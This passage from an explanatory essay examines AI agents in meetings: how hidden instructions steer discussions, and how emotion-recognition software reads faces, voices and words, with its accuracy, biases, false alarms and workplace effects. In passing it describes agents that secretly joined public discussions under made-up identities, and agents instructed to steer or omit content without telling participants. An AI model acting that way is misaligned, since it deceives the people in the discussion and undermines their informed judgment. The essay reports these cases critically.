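Small changes to an agent's instructions can alter its influence. Chen, Liu and colleagues measured the ratio of agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions to their influence on the words. Telling the agents to stick to their own wording more than doubled this ratio, while telling them to imitate their partners cut it by 43%. In another experiment by Riedl and colleagues, people answered customer complaints with help from a version of ChatGPT instructed to be either empathic or formal. In a face-to-face interview afterwards, these people were 16% more likely to use words that their version had used than comparable words it had not.

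The vendor of a commercial agent normally writes its basic instructions. The employer may be able to add to them, and the host may supply an agenda or a goal. The interests of the vendor, employer and host can differ from those of the participants. For example, an employer could tell an agent to concentrate on solutions that cost nothing. In a meeting about overtime, the agent's summaries might then leave out a proposal to hire more staff, with no sign to participants that anything was omitted.

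Participants in these experiments could not see the instructions either. Córdova and colleagues told their facilitator to make its messages sound natural and not to reveal what type of intervention each one was. Someone who read strong reasons for candidate B therefore couldn't tell that the software was instructed to argue for a rival to whichever candidate the group preferred. This secrecy may be justified because people can easily dismiss an objection they know is routine, but they also need to know it is routine to judge how much it means. Sending messages privately makes this even harder. Some participants with private facilitators disliked that each member got different responses, and people rated the public facilitator significantly better on seven of eight questions.

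At a minimum, people should be told when a participant is an AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses messages from agents that secretly joined public discussions in a field experiment. The experiment ended early, and moderators and users objected to the hidden automation and made-up identities. Disclosure may also make people more careful. In the experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues, people were less willing to adopt a description if they believed an AI had written it, except in the group where agents were the majority.

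Labeling an agent as an AI doesn't remove its influence or show participants what it has been instructed to do. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that added missing arguments to ten-minute group chats about AI in health care. The bot broadened the discussion even when participants knew it was an AI. This is also steering, though many groups would welcome it.

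### How an agent differs from a human chair

Human chairs also steer discussions when they set the agenda, choose the next speaker, sum up and decide when to move on, and they often have a stake in the result. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, found that 200 people discussing policy in Hebrew changed their opinions about as much after talking with a person as with an AI. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably affect a team much as their AI did. A chair's motives can't be published, so in one respect an agent is easier to examine. Córdova and colleagues could publish everything they had told their AI facilitator.

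Human chairs also steer discussions, so steering is not in itself a reason to object to an agent, but an agent's influence is harder to discount. If the chair runs the sales department, colleagues usually know this and can allow for it. An agent doesn't belong to a department, so people may take its summary as a neutral record. They may also be influenced by an agent they distrust, as the teams with the Puzzle Master discussed what it mentioned even though they didn't trust it.

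Publishing an agent's instructions would help, but it would not reveal every influence on its behavior. Lisa's instructions gave it a preference of its own, but its tendency to side with the more insistent person seems to have come from the content of the conversation. Riedl and colleagues point out that people can review and edit an instruction sheet, whereas a generative AI system's output varies and is much harder to audit.

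The same model can also run many meetings, so its bias can add up across them. Suppose 1,000 groups each choose between two equally good suppliers, and each chair's bias gives one supplier a 60% chance of being chosen. If half the chairs favour each supplier, both win about 500 contracts. If one model chairs every meeting and always favours the same supplier to that degree, that supplier wins about 600, and no individual meeting looks unusual.

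Little research has tested whether meeting agents have such shared biases. In the shape experiment, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than the people's before anyone had interacted, which is consistent with shared biases. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) hypothesizes that generic agents may bring a relatively narrow range of perspectives. A vendor could look for a bias by replaying recorded discussions with the suppliers' names swapped and checking whether the agent brings up the same facts and prompts the same people. Participants can't make this comparison because they see each meeting only once.

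## How emotions are inferred from faces, voices and words

An agent can also influence a meeting by reporting on the people in it. The agent that told the chair that Priya seemed frustrated inferred this from video, sound and a transcript, using a model that had learned which emotional labels usually go with such material.

### What the software measures

Software finds the face in each video frame and tracks points such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth. It uses their positions to estimate which muscles have moved. Researchers often describe these movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which divides them into "action units", such as a lowered brow or a raised lip corner. A second model can then infer an emotion from the movements. Other software estimates the probabilities of different emotions directly from the image, such as 60% angry and 30% neutral.

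A voice recording provides pitch, loudness, pace and pauses. Engineers used to choose such features by hand, but networks that learn their own features from speech have largely replaced this approach, according to *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026). The voice is most useful for telling how worked up someone sounds, while words are often better for telling whether the person is pleased or upset. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026), El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost trained separate audio and text models on podcasts to predict listeners' ratings, then tested them on recorded monologues. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the audio model scored 0.48 for how worked up the speaker sounded, and the text models scored 0.11. For how positive or negative the speaker sounded, the better text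 model scored 0.64 and the audio model 0.42.

The simplest way to analyse words is to look each one up in a dictionary of emotional ratings, but this ignores context. A large language model can use the whole passage. *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in a two-week study in which 19 people described events in their lives to an AI companion and rated their own feelings. The dictionary's estimates of how pleasant people felt correlated at 0.32 with their own ratings, while estimates from the language model Claude Opus 4.8 correlated at 0.64. The model's correlation rose to 0.68 when its instructions made it reason about how the person had interpreted the event.

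A transcript leaves out much of the evidence about how emotionally aroused a speaker is. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) describes an earlier study in which some people rated Canadian parliamentary speeches from transcripts and others from video. The two groups largely agreed on how positive the speeches were (a correlation of 0.71) but hardly at all on how aroused the speakers were (0.12).

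Many systems therefore combine face, voice and words. They can merge the measurements and analyse them with a single model, or use a separate model for each signal and then combine the estimates. In a third design, the network learns how much weight to give each signal at each moment. Emotions are harder to infer when the signals conflict. A smile with a tense voice may mean sarcasm, politeness or nerves, and a single combined score hides the conflict.

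### Named emotions and scales

Some systems choose from a list of named emotions. The best-known list comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman and contains anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It leaves out much of what people feel in meetings, such as boredom and confusion, so some researchers use longer lists. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 27 emotions plus "neutral".

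Other systems place a feeling on scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from calm to activated. Together they give four broad states:

| | Low arousal | High arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | Calm | Excited |
| Unpleasant | Dejected | Anxious |

Arousal means how energized a person feels. It is often described as intensity, but grief can be intense and leave a person with little energy. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so some researchers separate them with a third scale, dominance, which measures how much in control a person feels.

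A product can also measure emotion on scales but report it as a single word. If an agent estimates that Priya's state is unpleasant and fairly activated, it might report "frustrated", although "worried" and other words would also fit. The chair can't tell that the software selected one word from several.

### One vendor's method for group calls

Uniphore's *How It Works* explains how the company's software analyses emotions in video meetings, mainly sales calls. Saurabh Saxena, a vice-president of software engineering there, describes roughly these steps:

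1. The software separates the video into one tile per participant, follows people if they change seats, and splits each tile into 24 images a second.
2. It places a mesh of about 20 tracking points on each face. A neural network trained on about a million images uses them to estimate which of Ekman's six emotions the person is showing.
3. It estimates the emotion's valence and rates its arousal as high, medium or low.
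4. Other networks analyse tone of voice and the transcript, and look for signs such as politeness, hesitation and fast speech.
5. A mathematical model merges face, tone and text into a single value, adjusted for how each person usually looks.
6. To judge the group, the software looks for periods when more than one person showed a negative emotion. It gives small talk less weight than discussion of the topic.

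The adjustment in step 5 should help with people who always look stern. But it could also hide the distress of someone who is unhappy in every meeting, because the software would come to treat that person's unhappiness as neutral.

Uniphore gives no accuracy figures in this account, and its staff have described the product quite differently. Saxena says the face analysis can "glean the actual emotion". Patrick Ehlen, the company's vice-president of AI, told the business publication Raconteur that no AI system can read a person's internal state with high accuracy. He called the technology unreliable for "very big, critical decisions" but thought it could help a salesperson notice when someone on a crowded call seemed interested.

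### A frown, an impression and a feeling

Suppose Priya's brows draw together while Tom presents the budget. Someone might use software to support any of these claims:

- Priya frowned.
- People watching her would say that she looks angry.
- Priya is angry.

Anyone can check the frown against the recording, and some vendors try to report only visible behaviour of this kind. The chief executive of Sybill, another company that analyses sales calls, told Raconteur that you cannot tell whether people are angry just by looking at their faces. He said his software looks for behaviour such as nodding, which it could identify with up to 95% precision. The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) likewise says that software might detect facial movements but does not detect their psychological meaning.

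Who labelled a model's training data determines whether the model can support either of the other claims. In most datasets, observers labelled clips they watched or heard, so a model trained on them learns at best to predict what observers would say. Uniphore doesn't say who labelled its million images, but the labellers presumably didn't ask everyone pictured how they felt. In some datasets, actors portray an emotion such as anger on request, so the data show what acted anger looks like.

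To learn whether people are angry, developers need people's own reports of how they feel. These reports are imperfect too, since people can misjudge their feelings or prefer not to admit them, but no other standard is obviously better. Self-reports are also rare. El-Tawil and colleagues knew of only two speech collections in which speakers had rated their own valence and arousal.

In one of the two, people gave monologues and rated their feelings straight afterwards. Observers' ratings agreed moderately with these self-ratings on valence (0.30) and not at all on arousal (−0.04). In the other, which contains acted conversations, agreement was much higher (0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal). But those speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they may have judged themselves partly as an observer would.

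### The dispute over faces

Ekman's list is often taught together with the idea that each emotion has its own facial expression. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) tested this idea against research on adults in different cultures, infants and children, and people blind from birth. They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but concluded that the link is too weak and too variable for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face.

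They object that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face, so an agent that looks for scowls will miss a lot of anger. People also make the same face for other reasons. Priya may scowl because she is concentrating, the sun is in her eyes, or her screen has frozen. Even if scowling is more common in angry people, most scowls in a meeting could come from people who aren't angry.

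Barrett also took part in a study of photographs of actors, described in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*. She reasoned that if scowls had evolved to signal anger, skilled actors should scowl when portraying anger and only then. Instead, the actors used many different expressions for the same emotion, and similar expressions for different emotions.

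Defenders of basic emotions reply that they expect such variation. Ekman argued that people learn "display rules" about when to show, exaggerate or hide a feeling. On this view, an angry employee who smiles at the boss is suppressing an angry expression, so the smile is not evidence against the theory. A real but noisy signal would also produce the above-chance links that Barrett and colleagues found.

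This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a meeting agent much. Workplaces have strong display rules, and the agent receives only what people choose or happen to show. If Priya smiles when she is angry, the software receives only the smile, whether or not anger has a universal expression that she is hiding.

Other researchers accept that faces are ambiguous and add context. Quan and colleagues, for example, instructed their language model to work out what an event meant to the person. This improved its estimates only slightly, but the model already had a large advantage over the dictionary because it could use the situation as context.

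El-Tawil and colleagues found that context of this kind works best when people talk about something that matters to them. They had a language model score each monologue from 1 to 5 for its significance to the speaker. One model's estimates of valence agreed closely with the speakers' own ratings (0.8) for monologues that scored 5, but agreement was near zero for those that scored 1 or 2. Much of the talk in a budget meeting would probably score 1 or 2.

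An agent that also uses context may rely very little on a person's face. If Tom has just rejected Priya's proposal and the agent infers from this that she is angry, it is estimating how people usually feel in her position. That may be a good guess, but it will be wrong about anyone who reacts unusually.

### How accurate current models are

*E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models on short clips from existing video collections. *Multimodal Temporal Modeling for Continuous Group Emotion Recognition in Multi-party Dialogues* (Iwata, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model for three-person discussions. The scores below use different measures, so they are not directly comparable.

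| Test | Material | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | Accounts of events in people's own lives, as text | Own reports | Correlation of 0.68 for valence, 0.24 for arousal |
| El-Tawil and colleagues, several models | Monologues | Own reports | Agreement of about 0.3 for valence, about 0 for arousal |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Short clips, without sound | Observers | 70% of questions about single clips right (40% by chance) |
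| Licht, Qwen 3 Omni | Actors speaking set sentences | Observers | Correlation of 0.72 for arousal |
| Licht, Gemini 3 Flash | Parliamentary debates | Observers | Correlation of 0.46 for arousal |
| Iwata and colleagues, purpose-built model | Three-person discussions | Observers | Agreement of 0.83 for valence, 0.81 for arousal |

None of these tests compares a model's readings of a natural group conversation with the participants' own reports, which is the test the agent reporting on Priya would need to pass. The closest are small studies in *Applied Emotion AI*, in which Bissinger, Herdin and Märtin ran facial-expression software on video conferences. They found that the software, human observers and participants disagreed in certain situations, but the paper gives no figures.

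The best result against people's own reports comes from Quan and colleagues, who used data from 1,093 sessions. The model's estimates of valence were off by an average of 1.2 points on a nine-point scale. But it had advantages over a meeting agent, because participants were deliberately describing emotional events to it, one person at a time. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a longer paper on the same study, adds that the model had a summary of an interview with each person, an example of how that person rated an event, and notes on its own earlier errors.

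Even so, it was poor at judging arousal (the strength of a feeling), and eight of the 19 participants described cases where it got this wrong. One said that it took her emotions "way too extreme", and another distinguished venting from being angry. The model received only text. Adding tone of voice might bring a model's ratings closer to those of listeners, but not to what speakers report. The audio model that El-Tawil and colleagues tested on monologues scored 0.48 against observers' ratings of arousal and only 0.03 against the speakers' own.

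Quan and colleagues also found that how well people felt understood was only weakly related to the accuracy of the estimates. Participants never saw the estimates and were judging the conversation. Users' impressions are therefore a poor guide to accuracy here, just as they were to the quality of group decisions.

Results from actors don't carry over well to ordinary speech. After adjusting for disagreement among the human raters, Licht puts the best correlation at 0.83 for actors and 0.50 for parliamentary debates. Masking the background and removing noise from the debates did not consistently help, so poor recordings probably don't fully explain the gap. Actors asked to sound angry have a reason to make the anger obvious, but politicians and colleagues may not.

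Benchmarks can make the task easier in other ways. *VIBE* (2025) draws on more than 9,000 clips from television shows, each under four seconds long, and uses only those labelled with an emotion other than neutral. In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4 helped draft the labels, though people checked them. Its score still fell from 70% to 52% when a question required comparing two clips.

### Natural group conversation

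Iwata and colleagues used discussions that are closer to a real meeting. Their 36 recordings, each about six minutes long, are of three-person conversations among Japanese students and other members of the same laboratories. Five annotators continuously rated the group's valence and arousal from −2 to +2, and marked periods when members' feelings differed too much for one rating.

The annotators rated the groups as neutral more than 85% of the time. They also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.36 for valence and 0.30 for arousal, though part of the disagreement came from small differences in timing. Agreement on whether a group had mixed positive and negative feelings was only 0.10.

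The model's high scores show that it can follow the average of these five opinions. It did better with audio alone than with video alone, and best with both. Laughter may explain some of audio's advantage, because annotators rated valence and arousal higher the more people were laughing. When members' feelings diverged, the model's average error roughly doubled for valence and nearly tripled for arousal. An agent would often be most useful at such moments, for example when two people are enjoying a discussion and the third is not.

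The test provides almost no evidence on whether the model can detect distress. Annotators rated valence as negative for a total of a little over one minute in 3.7 hours of recordings, and for about two seconds in the part that Iwata and colleagues set aside for testing. A model could miss every negative moment and still score very well. The test recordings also came from only two groups.

### Who is more likely to be misread

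In the parliamentary debates, the models' errors differed by the speaker's gender. Compared with human ratings, four of the five models in Licht's main comparison overestimated women's emotional arousal relative to men's. The differences were small, at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and the fifth model erred in the opposite direction. People may have a similar bias. Human raters scored female actors about 5 points higher than male actors who had received the same instructions, but Licht can't tell whether the women showed more emotion or the raters only thought so.

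Barrett and colleagues found that the way people communicate emotions varies substantially across cultures. A model trained mainly on one population may therefore misread another. Iwata and colleagues warn that their model may carry cultural biases from its Japanese recordings.

These tests of video and audio models give little evidence on race. In a related study of writing, Li and colleagues asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then asked others to guess the labels. They scored the guesses from 0 to 1, penalizing both missed and wrongly added emotions. Annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and those who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. Language models from 2024 scored 0.40, which is still low. Because Li and colleagues matched people on all three traits at once, the result can't show how much race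 mattered.

A more basic problem is that software may interpret the ordinary behaviour of disabled or neurodivergent people as a feeling. The diagnostic criteria for autism that Bissinger and colleagues quote include differences in eye contact, facial expression and gesture. An autistic colleague who looks away to concentrate could appear uninterested to software trained on other people. Facial paralysis can make a contented person look blank, and a product that measures hesitation may count a stammer. A personal baseline corrects for a face that is always a little sterner than average, but it doesn't help if a movement means something different for that person than for most people.

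Video calls may add errors of their own. For *VIP-MINGLE*, Chang, Bodi and colleagues (2026) recorded 32 groups playing a trivia game both in person and on Zoom. Emotion software detected more disgust and more neutral expressions on Zoom, and less happiness, surprise and fear. Players may really have been less expressive on Zoom, and independent raters thought they enjoyed those sessions less. But players had little reason to feel more disgusted on Zoom, so some of the difference may come from how people hold their faces in front of a camera. The players didn't report their feelings during the game, so the recordings can't show whether the software misread them.

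Picture quality and a person's appearance can also affect the results. Bissinger and colleagues describe how the German broadcaster BR tested software that assesses job applicants from video. When BR changed the background or the video quality, or added glasses or a head covering, the results for the same person changed. The software assessed personality rather than emotion, but it used the same sort of evidence (face, voice and gestures).

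People also fake or suppress emotions at work. In an interview study of 15 US workers that Bissinger and colleagues summarise, some said they did this to meet their employer's expectations or to control the software's results. Uniphore's Ehlen accepts that people may behave differently once they know they are being recorded, and that the AI may then work less well until the company retrains it. An agent might therefore be least accurate with the people who have the most reason to worry about its readings.

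### Why most alerts can be wrong

As with corrections of factual errors, the rarer the thing a detector looks for, the larger the share of its alerts that will be false. Suppose that eight people meet for an hour and an agent checks each of them for distress once a minute, which makes 480 one-minute windows. Someone is distressed in 5% of them, or 24. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the windows with distress, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 90% of the windows without it. (These figures are invented. No test described above measures how well a system detects distress in a live meeting.)

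| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Not distressed | 46 | 410 | 456 |
| Total | 65 | 415 | 480 |

About 19 distress flags are right and 46 are wrong, so only about 30% of the flags are correct. The share is this low because windows without distress outnumber windows with distress by 19 to 1. If distress occurred in 1% of windows, only about 7% of the flags would be correct.

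A vendor could truthfully make this detector sound much better. It classifies about 90% of all windows correctly, although a detector that never flagged anyone would get 95%. On a benchmark in which half the clips showed distress, 89% of its flags would be right. It therefore matters that researchers often remove neutral clips from their tests.

With the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 96% for half the flags in the meeting to be right, and to about 99.5% for 90% of them to be right.

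Waiting until at least two people seem upset, much as Uniphore's software looks for shared negative emotion, might not help much. If nobody in the meeting were distressed and errors were independent, the detector would still wrongly flag at least two of the eight people in 19% of minutes, or about 11 times in the hour.

In practice the software, like Jarvis's monitor, will tend to repeat its mistakes, for example by misreading the same person's resting expression every minute. The 46 false flags might then fall mostly on one or two people, and repeated flags for the same person would look like strong evidence to a chair.

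## What happens when a group's emotions are reported back to it

In the imaginary conference call, the agent told only the chair that Priya seemed frustrated. It could instead have told Priya, posted the message to all six colleagues, or added it to a report for the company. Who receives the message determines what it can achieve and who is harmed if it is wrong.

The usual argument for reporting a group's emotions is that emotions spread. *Generative Intelligence Systems in the Flow of Group Emotions* (2025) cites a 2002 study in which group members caught each other's moods. Good moods improved cooperation and bad ones made conflict worse, so an agent that noticed a bad mood early might be able to stop it from spreading.

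The main trials of emotional feedback on video calls date from 2020 and 2021. The software has improved a lot since then, but people's reactions to it have probably changed less.

### Showing people their own readings

A private reading is meant to help people notice something about themselves, such as a raised voice, and let them decide what to do about it. *Immediate or Reflective?* (Samrose, Rawassizadeh and Hoque, 2020) tested this with 40 people aged 18 to 24, in groups of four who disagreed about subjects such as gun control and abortion. Each group held two 15-minute video discussions, for 20 sessions in all.

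During the first discussion, half the groups had a live display that showed each person only their own results. It showed how much they had talked, how often they had been part of an interruption, how loud they were, and whether their face looked negative (red), neutral (yellow) or positive (green). The other groups had no display but watched a talk about good conversation beforehand. Nobody had a display in the second discussion.

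| Average share of the discussion | Groups with the display | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Positive facial expression, first discussion | 10% | 27% |
| Talking too little, first discussion | 43% | 32% |
| Talking too little, second discussion (no display) | 17% | 40% |

The differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. The difference in the middle row could be due to chance, so the evidence that the display made people talk less comes mostly from interviews. Participants described awkward silences because nobody wanted to start speaking and push up the interruption count. They also said that, with the score in mind, they had tried to keep their faces neutral because the subjects were serious.

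The researchers think that people talked more in the second discussion because they had learned from the feedback. But relief may also have played a part, since one participant admitted to talking a bit too much the second time after struggling to hold back while watching the meter. The second discussion immediately followed the first, so the trial can't show whether any effect lasts. The trial had only ten groups, and the analysis treated members of the same group as independent, even though one person can talk more only if the others talk less. The display also combined four measures, so the trial can't show what effect the emotional one had on its own.

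Reporting emotions after the meeting avoids distracting people during it. For *MeetingCoach*, Samrose, McDuff and colleagues (2021) recorded eight teams at a technology company for four weeks and built each person a dashboard with a video, a transcript, a chart of who spoke when, and a private record of their own facial expressions. The dashboard also gave advice, such as suggesting that someone whose face had looked negative raise any concerns about the agenda. This is a fairly safe way to use an uncertain reading, because a person with no concerns can ignore the suggestion.

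The 23 people who rated the dashboard had each used it only once. They predicted that it would make them more aware of how they behaved in meetings (5.5 out of 7) and were less sure that it would make meetings more effective (4.5). They found the video and the speaking chart useful, but the emotional readings much less so. Most faces had looked neutral most of the time, which left little to learn from, and one person objected that the software might treat a serious face as a negative one. In an earlier survey of 120 employees, people said they didn't want emotional readings, partly because they doubted the readings would be accurate and partly because they didn't know what they would do with them.

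### Telling the whole group

An agent that tells everyone a discussion is getting heated gives the group a chance to deal with the tension. Otherwise, colleagues may each wait for somebody else to mention it.

The closest thing to a test of this with a current language model is an experiment on two-party disputes. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had 164 people each play an online seller in a typed argument with an AI buyer about a basketball jersey. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online with no professional training, and some had none. After each message, the AI mediator used a small version of GPT-5 to rate from one to ten whether it should step in. If the rating was above seven, the full version wrote a message.

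Another language model scored the emotion in the sellers' messages. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly with human mediators, or at comparable points in disputes without a mediator. But the scores are not very reliable, because they combine anger, fear and sadness, and when Hale and Gratch compared the model's ratings with people's, the correlation was 0.58 for anger, 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear.

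The calmer messages also did not clearly lead to more agreements. Sellers or buyers walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

Even if the sellers did calm down, the experiment doesn't show that naming their feelings helped. The mediators knew what each side wanted most, so they could also suggest trade-offs. The AI did this at 38% of its opportunities and the human mediators at 7%. Sellers may have been less angry because someone had made a useful proposal. Mediators also don't always want people to express less anger. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely.

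Posting a reading of someone's emotions to a whole meeting can also harm that person. Suppose Priya is concentrating on the figures and the agent posts that she seems frustrated with the budget. Her colleagues now listen for frustration in whatever she says next. If she denies it, she may sound irritable, and if she says nothing, they will assume the agent was right.

The software's apparent neutrality makes this worse. *Smile for the Camera* (2017), an early paper on policy for emotion-reading AI, argues that the technology creates the illusion of objective data about people's emotions. The designers of the 2020 display kept its results private for a related reason. They feared that if a group kept hearing that one member interrupted a lot, it would treat that person differently even when they weren't interrupting.

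Reporting only an average may not protect anyone's privacy in a small group. The MeetingCoach dashboard gave everyone a graph of the team's facial emotion over time, and the smallest team had three members. In a team of three, anyone who knows the average and their own score can work out the average of the other two. If one of those two has their camera off, they can work out the other's exact score.

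Public feedback can make sense for some kinds of behaviour. As the trial of a virtual co-host suggested, people who talk too much can easily ignore a private message, and a shared display of speaking times puts more pressure on them. They can respond by talking less, which is what the group wanted. But someone whose frustration appears on a shared screen can't stop being frustrated on request, and the quickest way for them to improve the reading is to look less frustrated.

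### Telling the presenter or host

People who present online often can't tell whether anyone is following. *AffectiveSpotlight* (Murali, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 175 employees, and 83% said they missed useful reactions from the audience. Respondents most wanted to know about confusion and engagement.

The researchers built a program for Microsoft Teams that scores the faces in the audience and shows the presenter the most expressive one, choosing again every 15 seconds. It gives the most weight to reactions such as nods and furrowed brows, which it treats as a possible sign of confusion. The presenter sees video of a colleague's face with no emotion label and decides what the expression means, so at worst, a misreading by the software causes it to show a less interesting face.

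In the trial, 14 presenters each gave three talks of about five minutes to a small audience, 117 people in total. They used the program for one talk, a version that picked faces at random for another, and the normal Teams display for the third.

| Average result | Expressive faces | Random faces | Normal display |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily presenters could see reactions (out of 7) | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
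| How aware presenters were of their own performance (out of 7) | 5.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Length of talk, in seconds | 264 | 202 | 207 |
| Audience's satisfaction with the talk (out of 7) | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

Presenters liked the program, and their ratings of their own talks came closer to the audience's. The comparison with random faces suggests that the choice of faces helped, not just the large picture. One audience member who wasn't convinced by a point noticed that the presenter spent longer on it. But overall, audiences rated the talks no better.

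The program also gave presenters a skewed view of the audience. It showed only 40% of the listeners, or about three people in a typical group, while the random version showed 87%. A confused person with a still face might never appear. One listener complained that the presenter kept joking because one or two people found it funny. Several presenters suggested mixing in some random faces, which would be easy to do. Seeing confused faces prompted one presenter to adapt the talk but threw another off.

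This design would be less useful to the chair of the conference call, who can already see five faces. An agent would add something there only if it interpreted those faces, and the chair would then have to decide how far to trust the interpretation. The chair also has power over Priya that a presenter seldom has over a listener.

Help interpreting emotions could matter most to people who struggle to read social cues. Samrose, Rawassizadeh and Hoque mention earlier aids designed for autistic people, including a phone app that guides users step by step through real conversations. An autistic colleague might welcome a private note that Priya's "fine" probably didn't mean yes. But the note would still be a guess about Priya, and she might not know that anyone had received it. Feedback on the user's own voice, such as a warning that it has become very loud, avoids this problem because it describes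 only the person who asked for it.

### When the employer can see the readings

According to *My Boss the Computer* (2021), employers use emotion-sensing software to monitor workers' stress, alertness and attention. A company could in principle use it to find an overworked team before people resign. But the company also decides who gets promoted, so employees have good reason to make their readings look healthy.

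The MeetingCoach paper warns of this risk in its own system. Employees may feel coerced into joining a team's effort to improve its meetings, and employers could use the data to evaluate performance, with or without employees' direct knowledge.

Interviews at Google give some idea of how employees react. The proactive agent that Qadri and colleagues studied in team chats had a coaching function, meant to encourage healthy communication, that privately messaged people about the tone of what they had typed. This shocked several interviewees. One had seen a teammate get a message about a sarcastic joke that the agent had treated as serious. Another felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid complaints from the agent.

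Some teams then became more guarded. One person had tried to build a chat where people could be candid and felt that the agent undercut it. Another suspected that the team was using its chat less. Some people moved to private chats without the agent to discuss sensitive matters such as hiring, or just to have their own space. The interviews can't show how common these reactions were, and the interviews concern typed messages, not faces or voices.

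Qadri and colleagues point out that the agent collected much the same data as the company's existing email and chat systems. People felt watched because the agent took part in the conversation and commented on it. Software that silently analysed the same messages for managers would probably draw fewer complaints, at least until employees found out, but it could harm them more.

Some participants saw value in the coaching. One manager thought it would be good if the agent spoke up when the manager behaved badly in the team chat and no colleague dared to say so. An agent has no career to protect, so it can tell a boss things that a junior employee can't. In another team, an engineering lead publicly told the agent to stop talking. It replied privately that it would prefer to receive such feedback in private, and the lead was impressed enough to share the message with the group. Other participants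 insisted that only a person should give feedback on behaviour.

### How people adapt, and what the readings then miss

People who know that software is judging their emotions can change what they show much more easily than what they feel. Some US workers in the interview study mentioned earlier already changed what they showed to control the results. The readings then become less accurate, even though the group's mood appears to improve.

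In the invented eight-person meeting from the discussion of false alarms, for example, the detector checked 480 one-minute windows, 24 of which contained distress. It raised 65 flags, and 19 of them were right. If people learn to hide their distress completely in half of those 24 windows, the detector will catch only about 10 of the 24 and still raise 46 false flags. The total number of flags falls from 65 to 56, and the share that are right falls from 29% to 18%. A manager who looks only at the total will conclude that morale has improved, although people are distressed just as often.

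People may also start to change what they say. It is hard to object to a plan while sounding positive, so an employee who worries about tone may keep quiet. If Priya knows that the cheap venue has no step-free access but would have to contradict the chair to mention it, she may say nothing and the group may book the wrong place. Groups in hidden-profile experiments tend to overlook facts that only one person knows, and anything that discourages disagreement will add to the problem. The interviews at Google support the claim that people speak less freely, but they did not measure whether the teams made worse decisions as a result.

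The two effects can reinforce each other. If most unhappy participants hide how they feel, the few who don't will stand out more and have more reason to hide it too.

### Asking people instead

An agent could avoid many of these problems by asking people how they feel. Emily, the feedback agent that Houtti and colleagues tested in a laboratory and at a consulting firm, works this way. It passes on only the comments people approve. It records who spoke and for how long but doesn't try to infer what anyone felt.

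In the laboratory, people rated their meetings higher with Emily on four of five measures, including the quality of discussion. Speaking time was also more balanced, but the change was small enough to be chance (p = 0.11 in one analysis and 0.15 in another). Every group had its meeting with Emily second, so practice could explain some of the better ratings, though the researchers used a different task each time to limit this.

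The most striking result at the firm came from private reflection. One senior employee tried to rush through the questions before a meeting, and Emily pushed for a fuller answer. The employee then realised that meetings with a less experienced consultant had been frustrating both of them for months because they had been moving too fast. An emotion detector might have found the frustration, but it couldn't have identified the cause. The goal for the next meeting was to go back to basics.

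Asking works for larger audiences too. One of the older tools that Murali and colleagues review lets students mark the confusing points in an online lecture. Instructors found this more useful than comments at the end, because they could see exactly where people had got lost. Houtti and colleagues describe another tool, which asks team members to estimate how their teammates feel and then tells them how accurate they were. This gives people practice at judging each other's feelings instead of doing it for them.

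The main drawback of asking people how they feel is the effort it takes. Murali and colleagues note that answering questions during a talk distracts people, and that those who are absorbed or bored forget to answer. The busy consultants who tried Emily often rushed through its questions. People can also give false answers, especially if they fear the person who will read them. But a frightened employee will probably hide the feeling from a camera as well, and someone who answers a question at least knows what they have disclosed.

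The choice also depends on what the agent is looking for. Confusion during a presentation is common, passes quickly and is not very embarrassing, so a rough automatic signal may be worth having when nobody wants to stop and fill in a poll. Distress is rarer and more personal, and a mistake about it does more harm. In the conference call, the agent could have privately asked Priya whether she wanted the chair to know anything. She might have said no, or that the budget left out travel for the overseas staff, which the chair could have acted on straight away.

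## Consent and the handling of what is heard

An agent can ask Priya before passing on something about her, but it needs permission from everyone in the meeting to listen at all. Someone using a chatbot alone chooses the software that receives their words. In a meeting, one person invites the agent and it transcribes everybody. If Priya objects, she can leave the call and lose her say in the budget, or she can oppose the chair in front of her colleagues. Many people in her position would say nothing, and the others would take their silence as agreement.

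People in a meeting may also discuss someone who isn't there. If someone explains that an absent colleague needs step-free access because of an illness, this goes into the transcript even though nobody has asked the colleague for consent.

### Why everyone rarely agrees

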